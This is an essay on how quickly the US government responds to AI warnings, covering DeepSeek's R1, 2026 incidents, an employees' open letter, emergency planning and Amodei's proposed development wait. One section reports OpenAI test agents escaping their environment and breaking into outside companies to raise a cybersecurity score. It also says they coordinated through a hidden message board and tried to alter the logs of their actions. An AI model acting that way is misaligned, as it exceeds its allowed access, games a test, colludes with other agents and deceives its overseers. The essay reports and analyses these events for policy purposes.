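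### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, DeepSeek released R1, a low-cost Chinese model that surprised American officials. According to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, it performed about as well as some of OpenAI's best models. Many people in Washington had assumed that the United States had a comfortable lead. Intelligence agencies needed no time to obtain the model, because DeepSeek published it.

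In February Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that restricting AI would paralyse a very promising technology. In March OpenAI's chief lobbyist cited DeepSeek when asking for fewer regulations. Trump published his AI Action Plan in July, about six months after R1 appeared. In it he encouraged spending on energy, data centres and chip factories and promised to remove burdensome rules.

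Those six months are a poor measure of response time, because the administration had probably already chosen its direction. Egan, Michaels and Withers note in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* that within days of taking office, Trump signed an order to remove barriers to American AI. In several earlier cases, officials resisted a warning because it contradicted their policy. R1 seemed to confirm the administration's policy, and officials accepted the warning readily.

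R1 convinced officials that China was close behind, but not that AI progress itself might accelerate sharply. TIME reports that the Action Plan mentioned neither AGI nor the risk of losing control of superhuman systems. Dean Ball, who helped write the plan, said most people in the administration thought an intelligence explosion was unlikely.

### Two incidents in 2026

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos raised fears of large-scale cyberattacks. On 4 May the *New York Times* reported that the White House was considering a working group to oversee tests of powerful models before their release, according to *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026), a statement from a group that campaigns on AI risks. President Trump had issued an order on AI by 10 June, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked him to go further and make testing mandatory (Axios, *Anthropic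 CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The order came at most about five weeks after the press report. The White House must have known about the model before the report, so the time from warning to decision was longer than the time from report to order.

A more serious incident followed. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) identifies the companies as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI had given the test to about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to alter the records of their actions.

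*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, weeks before the breach, OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, 36 days after the disclosure. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training its own models.

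OpenAI ran the test and had the records, but it still failed to act on the signs for weeks. As in most of the historical cases, better intelligence collection would not have removed the delay. A government would have taken even longer, because it depended on the company to tell it about the signs.

The clearest official response came on 29 September, 70 days after the disclosure, when AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The accord included independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). Other warnings had added to the pressure by then, so the breach was probably not the only cause.

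### From an open letter to a draft law

One of those warnings was an open letter that AI company employees published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (MLex, 2026) quotes their request to support an international effort.

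| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | More than 1,200 employees publish their letter | 0 |
| 4 September | A New York State Assembly letter asks the companies to agree on a pace that outsiders can verify | 38 |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for oversight, and Altman agrees within hours | 46 |
| 25 September | The White House announces an AI dialogue and an incident channel with China | 59 |
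| 29 September | Companies sign the voluntary accord | 63 |
| 30 November | Amodei outlines legislation | 125 |

The first official decisions came about two months after the letter, and neither was binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the accord's terms as being that companies should press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. The New York State Assembly (2026) letter had asked for a jointly negotiated framework, but only as a supplement to government action. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, so any AI law passed by the new Congress would come more than five months after the letter.

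The date from which to measure the delay is debatable here too. Amodei had already called for mandatory testing and for power to block dangerous models on 10 June, 173 days before his November outline. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared governments to Treebeard, a Tolkien character who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

Deciding what to do took longest in this case. The employees and executives published their warnings, so the White House had them at once, but it had reason to question their motives because the companies were asking for limits on a technology from which they hoped to earn enormous profits. In September David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had drawn attention to the issue, was "orchestrated" (*David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, Hallas,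 2026). By late October politicians in Washington were coming to see the AI executives as a political liability, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026).

Suspicion of the motives behind warnings about AI is reasonable, but it does not show that the warnings are wrong. In 1962 officials distrusted John McCone's motives for warning about Cuba, but he was right about the missiles. The disclosure of the OpenAI breach is also hard to dismiss as lobbying, because the breach embarrassed the company that disclosed it.

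A more basic weakness of depending on companies is that American companies can warn the US government about their own models but know much less about a secret project in China. Most officials learned of R1 only when it was released. If a Chinese company kept its best model for internal research, there might be no release to alert them.

The new channel with Beijing is unlikely to fill that gap. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes statements in which both governments describe it as a channel for incidents. The American statement uses "super intelligence" for AI because Trump prefers that name. Before the summit, economic officials had also discussed early warnings of AI threats (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). Either side might use the channel to report an accident like OpenAI's, but neither would use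 it to announce its own dash. It could still help calm a false alarm like the one in 1983.

### Emergency plans in Washington

American officials began planning for AGI before any of these events. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, started a series of meetings in the White House Situation Room, where officials from several departments tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves. He told TIME about the process, but its details are classified, so there may be plans that outsiders cannot assess.

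Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, found no AI-related risks in the US federal government's National Preparedness Report. In one of their scenarios, which is close to a capability dash, an AI system speeds up a company's research tenfold, and some employees are worried about national security but do not know which officials to contact. *AI Emergency Preparedness* proposed a hotline, a dedicated emergency unit, regular drills and agreed triggers for activating a plan.

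In March 2025, Mitre told a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* that the government should have plans ready in case China unexpectedly got ahead (Mitre, 2025). Egan and colleagues were still asking for contingency plans that November. They considered the Action Plan a good start but thought it left open how agencies would carry it out and with what legal powers. They wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office, to lead on AI risks across the agencies.

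The September 2026 accord and a ten-person safety board that Trump said he would create could improve the flow of information to the government, but a president would still need to know what to do with it. RAND's exercises offer some practice. By late 2025 its team had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios, and *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) later reported on ten exercises about an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025 (CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*). Schwarzkopf's 1990 rehearsal was more useful than a discussion because it tested an actual plan.

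### Mandatory reports and measures held ready

Mandatory reporting would help governments collect information about AI progress faster. Chan and colleagues write that existing reporting rules either do not properly cover AI research inside companies or do not specify what companies must measure. They suggest standard reports on how much of the research AI systems do, how quickly algorithms improve, and how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Companies would also explain how they decide to give an AI system a larger role in research. Governments could prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence of an intelligence explosion emerged.

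In June, Anthropic proposed a risk report at least every six months and a 15-day deadline for reporting serious security incidents, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The 15-day limit would suit a breach like OpenAI's. Six months looks too long for a fast AI project. In the fast case described earlier, progress goes from twice to ten times today's pace in about 230 days, so a report could be out of date before people had finished discussing it. Monthly figures on a few indicators would probably be more useful than a long report twice a year.

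Somebody also has to check the figures. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reviewed a similar proposal from OpenAI and found it most detailed about overriding state laws and much vaguer about thresholds, measurement methods and the bodies that would assess the companies. Most of what the system would need had yet to be built, so even if Congress passed such a law quickly, it could take a long time to have any effect.

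### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei's November outline covers risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and government power to block training or release. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

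The effect of the wait depends on how long training takes. If training runs take three months, a 90-day wait would cut the number of generations a company could build each year from about four to two, and a 60-day wait would cut it to between two and three. If training became much faster, the wait would matter even more, because it would still limit the company to four to six generations a year.

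A wait would also give officials a deadline, and deadlines seem to have sped up decisions in the earlier crises. The proposed wait would cover the 40 days between the Havana sighting and Kennedy's speech, but not the 125 days between the employees' letter and Amodei's outline. Officials would need access to the model from the first day, so the wait would be of little use without the evaluators.

Companies could try to avoid the rule by improving a model in steps too small to count as "much stronger". The limit would also apply only to companies under American law, so it would give the US government more time to examine an American model but no extra time to respond to a rapid Chinese advance. It could also shorten American companies' lead by up to 90 days with each generation. The participants in RAND's exercise would probably have disagreed about the limit, as they did about China. Amodei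 proposes to deal with Chinese competition by seeking coordination with Beijing while keeping export controls on chips.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company would shape the rules to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. They reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if users can download them and remove the safeguards. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects that Anthropic is currently winning it and is preparing to sell shares to the public. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan has also been poorly received outside the company.

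The fixed-cost argument is strongest against a law requiring every developer to accept audits and embedded evaluators. It is weaker against the wait, which would mostly restrict the few companies able to build much stronger models, including Anthropic. Karpf's objection is harder to answer, because a rule that slows every leading company equally would tend to keep the leader ahead. Congress could reduce that advantage by exempting small developers and having a public body set the thresholds and choose the evaluators. Anthropic has proposed a system for assigning evaluators so that companies cannot pick the most lenient one.
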